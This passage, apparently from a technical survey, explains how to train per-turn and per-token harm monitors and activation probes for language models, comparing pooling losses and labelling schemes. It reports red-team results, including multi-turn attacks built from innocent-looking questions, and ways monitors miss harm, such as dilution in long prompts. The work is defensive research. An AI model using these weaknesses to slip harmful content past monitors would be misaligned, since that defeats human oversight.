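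The temperature $\tau$ determines how uneven the weights are. When $\tau$ is near zero, only the highest-scoring position counts. When it is very high, all positions count equally, which is the same as giving every position the exchange's label. Cunningham and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.

The averaging in step 2 stops a single odd token from causing a flag. If one token has a logit of 10 and the fifteen before it have −3, the average is −2.2, or a probability of 0.10, whereas the token alone would have a probability above 0.9999. Averaging also slightly delays detection. When an answer turns harmful and its logits jump from −3 to 3, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and stores only one number between tokens.

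The next table works through the weights for an exchange with only three positions, whose averaged logits are −3, −2 and 2.

| Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.007 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.018 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| **Weighted total** | | 0.18 | 2.08 |
| **Plain average** | | 1.77 | 0.77 |

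If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is small even though the probe scored two of the three positions as harmless. A plain average would make the loss nearly ten times as large, and training would reduce it by raising the two low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the one high score is a false alarm, and the weighting raises the loss from 0.77 to 2.08. This larger penalty suits a system in which one flag blocks everything that follows.

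According to the paper, positions with negative logits get negligible weight. That is true only when some other position scores much higher, because the weights always add up to 1. For logits of −3, −2 and −1, the weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The loss on a harmful exchange is then 1.67, and training mostly raises the score of the third position. The method depends on giving weight to negative logits, since a probe that began by scoring everything as harmless would otherwise hardly learn from harmful exchanges. But the third position may have the highest logit only because it contains a chemical's name.

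The weights also change during training. At the start, all logits are about equal, so the loss is close to that of inherited labels. As the logits at some positions grow larger than the rest, the loss becomes closer to that of maximum pooling.

In the phone-tracking example, suppose each exchange has two positions, the shared opening and its continuation. If all logits start at zero, each position has a weight of 0.5. The harmful exchange pushes the opening's logit up by 0.25 and the harmless one pushes it down by 0.25, so it doesn't move. The probe can still learn to tell the two continuations apart because they differ. Once the harmful continuation's logit has reached 4 and the harmless one's has reached −4, the opening's weight is 0.018 in the harmful exchange and 0.982 in the harmless one. The upward push on the opening is now 0.009 and the downward push is 0.491, so its score falls.

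This calculation treats the weights as constants. If the gradient also passes through the weights, training slightly lowers the two low scores in the table's harmful exchange, because moving weight away from them reduces the loss.

The downward push comes entirely from the harmless exchange, so it doesn't affect an opening that occurs only in attacks, like the role-play set-up in the running example. If the probe gives the set-up a logit of 4 and everything after it −4, nearly all the weight is on the set-up and the loss is close to zero. The weighting therefore doesn't replace harmless training conversations that begin like attacks.

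Cunningham and colleagues also tried training on the running maximum, the highest probability so far, because a system that stops at the first flag effectively treats the rest of the answer as harmful. Like maximum pooling, this trains only the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. A variant starts with each position's own score and gradually shifts to the running maximum. The softmax-weighted loss with averaging did better than both.

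### What the red-team tests measured

For the main tests, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. As labels, they used probabilities from a larger classifier that scored whole exchanges, though the original labels of 0 or 1 worked about as well. They used about a quarter of their training exchanges and found that adding more didn't help.

The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included none of these attacks. Each probe or classifier had a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, which represented ordinary traffic. An attack succeeded if the answer contained enough harmful detail and the classifier never flagged it.

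Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained without averaging or softmax weights. Adding either one reduced the success rate, and adding both reduced it most. With both, and with activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, as did probes with averaging windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. The full probe also did better than a separate small language model trained as a classifier and nearly matched one three times as large, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

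In this test, a flag anywhere in the exchange counts as a successful defence. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens and its harmful instructions run from token 100 to token 300. A flag at token 5 counts, before anything harmful has appeared, and so does a flag at token 390, after the user has read the instructions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate the attack success rate. The larger problem for a team that wants per-turn scores is that the test doesn't measure whether the flag falls where the harm begins.

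The 0.05% flag rate on live traffic comes from a two-stage system. The probe, this time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score was a weighted average of the two logits, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The probe therefore selected about 110 times as much traffic as the full system flagged, so a team that deploys only a probe shouldn't expect a 0.05% flag rate at that threshold. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability in the two-stage system.

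### Why the best pooling function depends on length

Many probes produce one score for a whole text instead of one per token. They require the same choice of pooling function as the turn classifiers in the previous section, but each bag contains far more instances.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares six pooling functions for probes on Llama 3.3 70B: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over 40 consecutive tokens, a softmax-weighted average, and an attention-weighted average whose weights come from a second learned vector. The probes are meant to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not anyone means harm.

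For the three logits in the earlier table, the mean is −1, or a probability of 0.27, and the maximum is 2, or 0.88. At the softmax temperature of 5 that McKenzie and colleagues use, the pooled logit for this example is almost zero. At a temperature of 1, it is 1.9. Softmax pooling can therefore give a result close to the mean or close to the maximum, depending on the temperature and the size of the logits.

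The attention, softmax and mean probes did best. The last-token probe did poorly throughout, and the two probes that take a maximum came close to the best only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all its tokens. Even their attention probe wrongly scored a question about taking a food delivery out through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

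The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on six test sets that differed considerably from their training data. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model used as a classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe is better at choosing conversations for further analysis than at making decisions that directly affect users.

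The mean did much worse in an earlier Anthropic study. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model they tested, whose running cost was 0.6% of the largest model's. They then used a probe trained in the same way to score each token, and took the highest value of an exponential moving average of the scores. This probe did better than a model with 2% of the largest model's running cost, but worse than one with 9%.

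The two probes were trained identically, so the improvement came from the pooling at test time. The study's explanation is that harmful text may be a tiny part of a long prompt and so have little effect on the mean. Suppose a 50-token passage has logits of 5 and all other tokens have logits of −3. The passage raises the mean from −3 to −1.67 in a 300-token text, but only to −2.87 in a 3,000-token text, an increase that may be smaller than the ordinary variation between harmless texts.

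The study also tested a probe that reads the activations after an added question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. This probe did about as well as the moving average, but the language model has to process the extra text. It also gives one score for the whole prompt, so it can't locate the harm without repeating the question after each turn.

### Making several windows count

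Even with averaging over 16 tokens, a probe can raise false alarms when harmless text is full of technical words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute this partly to the softmax weights, which let a few high-scoring places dominate the loss. Their alternative keeps the 16-token averages but takes the mean of the eight highest ones, and compares this single score with the exchange's label:

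$$z_{\text{exchange}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar z_t.$$

They also penalise variation between the averages on harmless exchanges. Each position gets a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the penalty is the weighted variance of the logits around their weighted mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

For logits of −3, −2 and 2, the penalty is 4.67. The penalty is multiplied by 0.01 in the training loss, so it adds only 0.047. Harmful exchanges are exempt because the evidence of harm may be in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. Applying the penalty to them made detection worse.

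He and colleagues describe the method as requiring several places in the text to support a harmful score, but the formulas don't guarantee this. The windows move forward one token at a time, so a single token is part of 16 of them. If that token has a very high logit and all the others are equally low, the 16 windows have identical averages, and the mean of the top eight equals the maximum. The variance penalty doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so it can't distinguish one continuous passage from scattered words. The method may still work better because it spreads the gradient over more tokens, but that is a weaker claim than the paper's.

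It scores well on long texts about weapons. The next table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over seven harmless test sets for chemical weapons and six general high-stakes test sets. The metric is a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, to emphasise the low rates a deployed monitor needs. Random guessing would score about 2%.

| Pooling | Chemical weapons | General high-stakes |
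|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Softmax | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Attention | 75.1 | 69.7 |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 70.1 | 62.8 |
| Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| Top eight windows with variance penalty | 81.7 | 66.5 |

The fourth row is a design Google researchers developed for the Gemini models. He and colleagues report that exchanges about weapons average about 3,000 tokens and general high-stakes exchanges about 300. The mean is by far the worst method on the longer exchanges but does slightly better than the last two methods on the shorter ones. This fits the dilution explanation, although the two groups also differ in subject and in how precisely their labels were defined.

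The choice of harmless examples also had a large effect. The top-eight probe scored 99.9 when the harmless texts were questions from a standard academic test and 68.0 when they were chemistry questions from WildChat. A test set of harmful red-team prompts and harmless exam questions mostly measures whether a probe can tell those two kinds of text apart.

The biology results are similar. On Qwen3-8B, the top-eight probe scored 94.1 and Anthropic's loss scored 86.7 on a test that mixed Anthropic's red-team attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations. The gap was much larger on a test that used only biology conversations, some of which broke the policy: 66.9 against 35.1 (calculated from the published average). The biology-only test is more informative, because a probe can do well on the mixed test just by recognising the subject. The advantage depends on the model, though. On Gemma 2 9B, the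 plain softmax probe scored 73.1 on the biology-only test and the top-eight probe scored 74.0.

To test the problem with technical words, He and colleagues wrote 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, that contained the names of dangerous agents. All the probes did worse on these prompts. The top-eight probe's ordinary AUC was higher than that of the probe trained with Anthropic's loss, by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, so it reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Most of the probes also flagged players asking for advice on a video game about spreading a virus.

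The choice of activations matters about as much as the choice of pooling. McKenzie and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total of what each layer adds. In chemistry tests on Llama by He and colleagues, a probe that read only the feed-forward outputs scored 12 points higher than one that read the residual stream. Attention outputs worked better for biology on the same model, so a team should test both on its own data before adopting a more complicated loss.

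### From token scores to turn scores

All these results are for whole exchanges. A team with a token probe can score each turn by taking the highest averaged logit within it. But if the assistant answers in five tokens, the 16-token window at the end of the answer still contains 11 tokens from the user's message, so a harmful question can make a harmless answer look harmful. Restarting the average at each turn avoids this, though scores for very short turns will be noisier.

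A more serious problem is that the softmax-weighted loss, like inherited labels, can teach a probe to keep its score high after the harm has passed, if the probe's input reflects the earlier turns. In the running example, the sixth of ten turns is harmful, and we can treat each turn as one position in the loss. The loss is 0.114 if the sixth turn has a logit of 3 and the others have −3, but it falls to 0.056 if turns 7 to 10 also have a logit of 3.

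The activations on turns 1 to 5 can't depend on turn 6, so a high score on those turns must come from something in them. The probe is therefore better suited to detecting harm somewhere in the conversation so far than to labelling each turn. When it works well, the first high-scoring turn is a reasonable guess at where the harm began, but later high scores are weak evidence that those turns are harmful themselves.

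*ParetoMIL*, a method for detecting risk early in dialogues, adopts the prefix target openly. Its scorer learns from labels on whole dialogues, encodes each turn together with what came before it, and pools the results so that the risk never falls as the dialogue continues. The running maximum is a simple rule with this property, and so is noisy-OR over the turns so far. For the five turn scores used in the previous section, they give:

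| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Running maximum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Running noisy-OR | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A risk score that can't fall makes sense for this target, since a thank-you at the end doesn't undo an earlier threat. The size of each rise also helps locate the harm. Here, the scores from both rules rise by about 0.6 at the third turn. Later harmful turns are harder to find this way. If the fifth turn also scored 0.70, the running maximum wouldn't change and noisy-OR would rise by only 0.14. A false alarm also stays in the score for the rest of the conversation.

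*ParetoMIL* trains a policy for when to raise an alert, rather than using a fixed threshold. It does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its decisions. A team can adjust a setting to change the balance between early and correct alerts without retraining the policy.

Unlike a fixed threshold on the current risk, this approach accounts for how much the next turn is likely to reveal. Suppose an alert now would be correct with probability 0.6, and waiting one more turn would raise that to 0.9. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong alert and 0.1 for each turn of delay, it is better to wait, because the expected penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the penalty for a turn of delay is 0.4, it is better to alert at once.

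*ParetoMIL* reports a better trade-off between earliness and accuracy than strong baselines. However, rewarding early alerts could make the policy worse at locating harmful turns. If every attack in the training data opens with the same role-play set-up, the policy gets its highest reward for alerting on the first turn, even if the harm comes five turns later. That may be acceptable for a monitor that ends conversations, but a reviewer who checks the flagged turn will find nothing wrong with it.

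Hu and colleagues' hierarchical detector reaches an F1 of 0.94 on whole conversations and also outputs a score for each turn. Its first stage encodes up to 256 tokens of each turn separately. Its second stage relates the turns to one another and can also use individual words from any of them. The multiple-instance loss for the per-turn output had zero weight, so training never adjusted that output, and its scores would be essentially arbitrary.

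Their results suggest that relations between turns help classify conversations. When they removed the part of the second stage that compares turns but kept the part that looks up individual words, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 92.1% to 78.3%, with almost no change in false alarms. The reduced network could still concentrate on the words of one decisive turn, so this is better evidence than their comparison with a plain average. However, the reduced network is also smaller, which may explain some of the drop.

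Hu and colleagues also examined the network's attention and found that the classification output gave the words in turn 21 about 16 times as much weight in jailbreaks as in safe conversations. They interpret this as a learned focus on late user turns, where harmful requests tend to appear. Conversation length could produce a similar pattern, because turn 21 gets no weight in a conversation with only eight turns. If the jailbreaks in the sample were longer on average, the ratio would rise even if the network weighted late turns the same way in both groups.

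Turning on the loss for single turns wouldn't by itself make this detector suitable for live monitoring. The second stage reads turn 10 when it processes turn 3, so the score for turn 3 could depend on messages that wouldn't exist yet in a live conversation. A team could instead rerun the detector on the conversation so far after every turn. This would take fairly little compute, since the first stage encodes each turn separately and can reuse its earlier results. But the detector learned from whole conversations, so the team would also need to train it on partial ones. If each partial conversation got the label of the whole, training would again push the scores for shared openings towards 0.5.

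## Adding turn labels where they help most

Some errors remain no matter how many conversation-level labels are added. One is the role-play shortcut, in which the classifier flags a harmless opening because every attack shares it. Labelling each turn of a single conversation is enough to reveal this error.

Turn labels can come from people, from a language model that reads the finished conversation, from simulated continuations, or from the classifier's own predictions within a labelled conversation. These sources differ in price and in what they measure.

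### Labels from people

In the running example, an annotator who labels 500 turns drawn from the whole data set finds about 25 harmful ones. An annotator who labels every turn in 50 harmful-labelled conversations makes the same number of judgements and finds about 50. They also correct the labels of about 450 harmless turns that wrongly inherited a harmful label from their conversation. The harmless-labelled conversations need no annotation as long as the standard MIL assumption holds.

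Asking annotators for only the first harmful turn takes even less work, because they can stop reading there. If that turn is equally likely to be anywhere in a ten-turn conversation, they read 5.5 turns on average. All earlier turns get a harmless label, and later ones stay unlabelled. The form needs a "no single turn" option, or annotators will pick a turn anyway.

The new labels can join the pooling loss as an extra term:

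$$L = L_{\text{conversation}} + \lambda \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{labelled}} \ell(s_t, y_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the turn labels count. In the earlier five-turn example, maximum pooling trained only the third turn and ignored the assistant's compliant answer in the fourth, which scored 0.20. If an annotator marks the fourth turn as harmful, the extra term pushes its score up with a strength of $5\lambda$. A high $\lambda$ has a cost, though, since a large model can simply memorise a few hundred labelled turns.

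### Which conversations to label first

In active learning, the classifier's current scores help decide what the annotator labels next. Carbonneau, Granger and Gagnon (2017), in *Bag-Level Aggregation for Multiple Instance Active Learning in Instance Classification Problems*, adapted this to bags. They start with inherited labels, train a classifier, have an annotator label every instance in one positive bag, retrain, and repeat. They prefer whole bags to isolated instances because part of a text is easier to label accurately when the annotator can see the rest.

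Their simpler method, AGIN, adds up the classifier's uncertainty over a bag. If $f(x)$ is the raw score of an instance, with zero at the decision boundary, the value of labelling bag $B$ is

$$g(B) = \sum_{x \in B} e^{-2|f(x)|}.$$

A conversation with one turn at 0 and nine at −2 has a sum of 1.16. A conversation with ten turns at −0.5 has a sum of 3.68, so it is labelled first, even though the other conversation has the most uncertain turn. The sum also favours long conversations, so a team that pays by the turn should probably divide the sum by the number of turns.

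The alternative, C-BAS, groups similar instances into clusters. It gives a cluster a high value if its instances come from both positive and negative bags, if their known or predicted labels disagree, and if many are still unlabelled. C-BAS multiplies the scores for these three criteria, so a cluster of greetings gets a value of zero once the classifier predicts that they are all harmless.

The experiments compared methods on 58 problems with images, birdsong or newsgroup posts, using F1 on test data averaged over the whole labelling process. AGIN was best or tied for best on 54 problems, C-BAS on 44, choosing the bag with the single most uncertain instance on 26, and choosing at random on 11. C-BAS did better than AGIN while there were few labels, but worse later.

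Neither method is good at finding the role-play shortcut. C-BAS gives the cluster of openings a value of zero, because they all come from harmful-labelled conversations and it treats their inherited labels as correct. AGIN gives them almost no value because the classifier is confident about them. Labelling whole conversations helps here, since any harmful conversation the annotator reads will include the opening. A shortcut that occurs in only 5% of harmful conversations could go unnoticed for much longer, so it makes sense to choose some conversations at random. With 50 random choices, the chance of missing such a shortcut is about 8%.

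Carbonneau and colleagues add that their methods may do poorly when instances in the same bag resemble each other, as turns in a conversation usually do. The methods also choose one bag at a time, so a team that sends annotators the 50 highest-ranked conversations at once may be sending them 50 versions of the same attack.

### Labels from a language model

A language model could label the turns in all 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example, using one call each. If the prompt includes the conversation's label, the model only has to find the harmful turn, which is easier than deciding whether there is one. But the label can lead the model, like a human annotator, to mark a turn as harmful when none is.

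Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used a language model in this way to build FineHarm, the collection of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token labels. They started with about 43,600 responses already labelled harmful or harmless. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each one. They then kept only harmful responses with at least one harmful sentence and harmless responses with none. Within harmful sentences, they labelled words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not function words such as prepositions.

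The published counts imply that about 9% of the harmful responses and 45% of the harmless ones were dropped. Some of the discarded harmless responses may have contained harm, but many were probably borderline texts that the sentence labels got wrong, and a monitor needs to train on those. The word labels are also inherited labels, because an ordinary noun like "email" counts as harmful if the sentence around it does. In the remaining harmful responses, about 46% of sentences and 33% of words were labeled harmful, far above a witness rate of 0.1.

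Li and colleagues used these labels to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as the assistant writes it. During training, a second scorer judges the whole response from its last token. The loss combines three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{response}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}, \qquad L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c + c\,m).$$

Here $c$ is the harm score of the whole response and $m$ is the highest token score. If the response scores 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the logic loss is 1.27. Raising the highest token score to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09. The loss penalizes a high response score without a high token score, but barely penalizes the reverse. If the response scores 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the loss is just 0.01, so training relies on the token labels to prevent that kind of false alarm.

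The next table gives the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, in percent. The first two columns of results are for ordinary classifiers trained on complete responses. The monitor flags a response once four tokens score above a threshold chosen on validation data.

| Base model | Ordinary, complete response | Ordinary, during generation | Monitor | Monitor without logic loss |
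|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 | 96.1 |

Training on partial text clearly helps a classifier that has to read partial text. The benefit of the logic loss is less certain. The largest ordinary classifier did worse than the two smaller ones on complete responses, which suggests that results vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the method.

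On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful response to flag it. But Li and colleagues measured accuracy only on whole responses, so the tokens that triggered the flags may not have been harmful. The monitor also reads the user's prompt, and harmful prompts produced nearly 99% of the harmful responses. After a harmful prompt, the monitor may only need to check whether the response begins with a refusal.

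### TurnGate and the first turn that enables harm

TurnGate trains on labels for the completing turn, where a conversation first contains enough to enable harm. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, made these labels while generating the conversations:

1. An attacking program gets a harmful objective in chemistry or cybersecurity and splits it into innocent-looking questions. It tries several next questions at each point and backtracks when the assistant refuses.
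2. After each candidate answer, a model judge decides whether the conversation so far would let a capable person achieve the objective.
3. The search stops at the first answer that passes this test, and that turn gets the harmful label. In this data set, a turn is a question together with its answer.
4. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, checks the labelled turn again. The researchers also verified that the conversation was still insufficient one turn earlier.

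Labelling is easier than monitoring because the judge has access to the attacker's objective and TurnGate doesn't. Still, models produced all these labels, and two models can miss the same things.

For the harmless class, the same program generated conversations about harmless questions with similar vocabulary. One discusses the sociology of drug trafficking over three turns. The dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, from 400 objectives of each kind. All conversations about the same objective are in the same split, so the test objectives are new to the classifier.

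Every harmful conversation in the data ends at its labelled turn. This suits a monitor that ends conversations, but a classifier can't learn from the data that a thank-you after the harmful answer is harmless. For a reviewer's tool, someone would have to add and label later turns.

TurnGate reads the conversation so far and the assistant's proposed answer, then passes or blocks the answer. It first learns from the turn labels, with more weight on more serious mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for blocking at the labelled turn and penalises early blocks, missed harm and blocks in harmless conversations.

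The table gives percentages of test conversations. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations passed and a timing score. The timing score is 1 for blocking at the labelled turn, 0 for a miss, and in between for an early block, such as 0.5 for blocking at turn 2 when the label is on turn 4.

| Method | Harmless passed | Harmful missed | Harmful blocked early | Blocked at labelled turn | F1 |
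|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.2, full conversation | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 51.6 |
| Trained on conversation labels | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 56.8 |
| Trained on turn labels | 93.0 | 73.8 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 36.1 |
| Turn labels, weighted | 84.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 61.0 |
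| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 69.9 |

The last four methods all train the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. Training on conversation labels gave a much higher F1 than training on unweighted turn labels and put more blocks on the labelled turn. This is probably because at most a quarter of the training turns have a "block" label, so a model trained without weights rarely blocks anything. Shen and colleagues' results therefore don't support their claim that training on conversation labels does worse than training on turn labels across the board.

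If a block at any turn counts as catching a harmful conversation, balanced accuracy is 0.76 for the model trained on conversation labels, 0.73 for the one trained on weighted turn labels and 0.83 for TurnGate. Turn labels alone therefore did little to separate harmful from harmless conversations. They helped mainly with timing, since the model trained on conversation labels blocked 63% of harmful conversations too early. The weighted model and TurnGate can be compared more reliably because they pass almost the same share of harmless conversations. Reinforcement learning more than halved the share of harmful conversations missed, but it also increased early blocks.

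Even TurnGate found the labelled turn in only 41% of harmful conversations. Its performance also depends on having training labels for the subject it is tested on. Its F1 on cybersecurity conversations was 74.5 after training on cybersecurity and 54.3 after training only on chemistry. When the attacking program could try another route after being blocked, attacks on TurnGate succeeded 26% of the time with the fewest attempts allowed and almost 68% with the most.

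### Scoring a prefix by continuing it

Another way to label turns is to simulate what might happen next. A program continues the conversation several times from the same prefix, a judge labels each completed conversation, and the share labeled harmful becomes the prefix's score.

The idea comes from mathematical reasoning, where a program can easily check whether a solution reaches the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes how to build training data for judging individual reasoning steps without human annotators. Reinforcement learning with the resulting step scores raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. This suggests the scores are useful for training, but doesn't show that each step's label is right.

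We can apply the method to the earlier conversation in which a user tries to find a former colleague through her running club. Suppose a simulator continues the conversation eight times from each of four points, and we count an ending as harmful if the assistant has given the place and time.

| Prefix ends after | Harmful endings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 2: the assistant lists three clubs | 0 of 8 | 0 |
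| Turn 4: the assistant advises him to leave her alone | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| Turn 6: the assistant names her club | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Turn 8: the assistant gives the place and time | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The prefix ending at turn 4 includes the user's plan to confront her but scores only 0.125, because the assistant has just refused to help and the simulated assistant usually keeps refusing. By turn 6, the score is 0.875, although the place and time haven't appeared yet. The scores are therefore estimates of $p_t$, the running forecast for the whole conversation, and 0.875 doesn't mean that turn 6 is 87.5% harmful.

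The forecast also depends on which models continue the conversation. If a stricter assistant always refused to give the place and time, the first six turns would score 0 even though their text is the same. If the simulator's input shows that the original conversation was harmful, it may steer every continuation towards harm and give even the list of running clubs a high score. In mathematics, a wrong step and a low chance of success coincide more often, because a solution that builds on a mistake seldom reaches the right answer.

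The difference between successive scores can help an annotator decide where to look. Here the largest rise, 0.75, comes between turns 4 and 6. But eight continuations give only a rough estimate. With no harmful endings, the true probability could be as high as 0.37, and with one it could be as high as 0.53, so the rise from 0 to 0.125 is weak evidence of a real increase. The one harmful ending may also be a false positive. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless endings will flag at least one of eight harmless endings about a third of the time. A team that labels a prefix harmful whenever the judge flags any ending would turn many of these mistakes into training labels.

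This method also needs a lot of computation. Continuing a ten-turn conversation eight times from each of its first nine turns means generating 360 turns and judging 72 endings. For the 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example, that is 360,000 generated turns, whereas having people label every turn would take 10,000 judgements.

The scores suit a monitor that should act before harm occurs. For a reviewer's tool, a team can ask a judge to decide, without considering what might follow, whether the prefix already contains harm, and label a turn harmful only if the judge finds harm.

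### Letting token predictions correct inherited labels

A monitor that scores every token needs far more labels than one that scores turns. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a monitor that classifies each token of an answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial while the assistant writes. Fang and colleagues count it among the systems that learn from token labels.

Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, avoid paying for token labels by letting the classifier revise inherited ones. ShieldHead is a small neural network that reads the last layer of a language model's activations. It trains on 37,976 prompt-response pairs, less a tenth kept for validation, that have separate labels for the prompt and the response. Every token starts with the label of the text it belongs to, and training then corrects these labels gradually:

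1. For each class, safe and unsafe, the method finds the tokens that the classifier is most confident about and keeps a moving average of their activations. This average is the class's prototype.
2. It compares every token's activations with both prototypes and converts the similarities into a probability $s$ that the token is unsafe.
3. It mixes this probability into the token's current label $Y$:

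$$Y_{\text{new}} = \sigma Y + (1-\sigma)s.$$

The labels don't change for the first 2,000 training steps, because the classifier's early predictions are poor. After that, $\sigma$ falls from 0.98 to 0.5. Suppose the word "the" in an unsafe answer starts with a label of 1 and its similarity to the prototypes gives $s = 0.2$. At $\sigma = 0.98$, one update lowers the label only to 0.984. At $\sigma = 0.5$, three updates lower it from 1 to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3.

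The same formula applies to safe texts, so it can raise the labels of tokens that are harmless under the standard MIL assumption. Keeping those labels at 0 would be an easy improvement. It is harder to correct for a shortcut the classifier has learned, because if the classifier is most confident about the role-play opening, the opening's activations become the prototype for harm.

Xuan and colleagues tested how much the corrections matter by training versions on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average F1 on three sets of prompts and two sets of responses.

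| Training | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for whole texts only | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Plus inherited token labels | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Plus corrected token labels | 78.1 | 81.7 |

Inherited token labels gave slightly worse scores than no token labels, while corrected ones helped a little. These scores are for whole texts, and the evidence on individual tokens is much weaker. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0% on 2,694 tokens that two annotators labelled from 30 prompt-response pairs. Calling every token unsafe would have given 78.6% and 64.8%.

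The annotators also marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe, so the test measured whether the text so far contained harm. The corrections are meant to stop harmless words in unsafe texts from counting as unsafe, but a classifier that correctly treated those words as safe would be marked wrong on any that came after the first unsafe token.

### Training a probe on a handful of harmful examples

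After reading 50 conversations, a team may have only three harmful turns of some rare kind, but it also has 10,000 turns from conversations labelled harmless. Discarding most of those 10,000 turns to balance the classes seems to be a mistake. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They compared balanced training sets with ones that kept all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

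With 1 to 10 positives, keeping all the negatives raised AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains in AUC almost disappeared. The linear probes used a weighted loss that gave positives and negatives equal total weight.

The researchers also asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using 10 or 20 times as many worked less well, probably because the probes learned the model's writing style.

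These averages cover the five probe designs with the highest AUC, so they may be somewhat optimistic for a team that has to choose a design before testing. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, and the tests left out emails that the model misclassified. When probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, keeping all the negatives raised AUC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points.

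The biggest gap for per-turn classification is that Tyagi and Heimersheim classified whole emails and answers. Harmless emails from the same collection are a natural comparison for spam, but a probe trained on three harmful turns about poisons and 10,000 turns about homework could easily end up detecting chemistry instead of harm. Using the harmless turns from the same 50 conversations would reduce that risk, and the annotator has already labelled them.

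## Using labels that belong to accounts

A ban gives a team one label for everything the account's owner wrote. Suppose a company bans an account with 40 conversations of 10 turns each, and two of the 400 turns are harmful. The witness rate is then 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in the running example.

Every turn can inherit its account's label. If the training set has equal numbers of turns from banned and unbanned accounts, the formula for inherited labels gives a learned score of about 0.60 for text that is 100 times as common among harmful turns as among harmless ones, and 0.50 for a plainly harmless turn. With conversation labels, the scores for these turns were 0.92 and 0.47.

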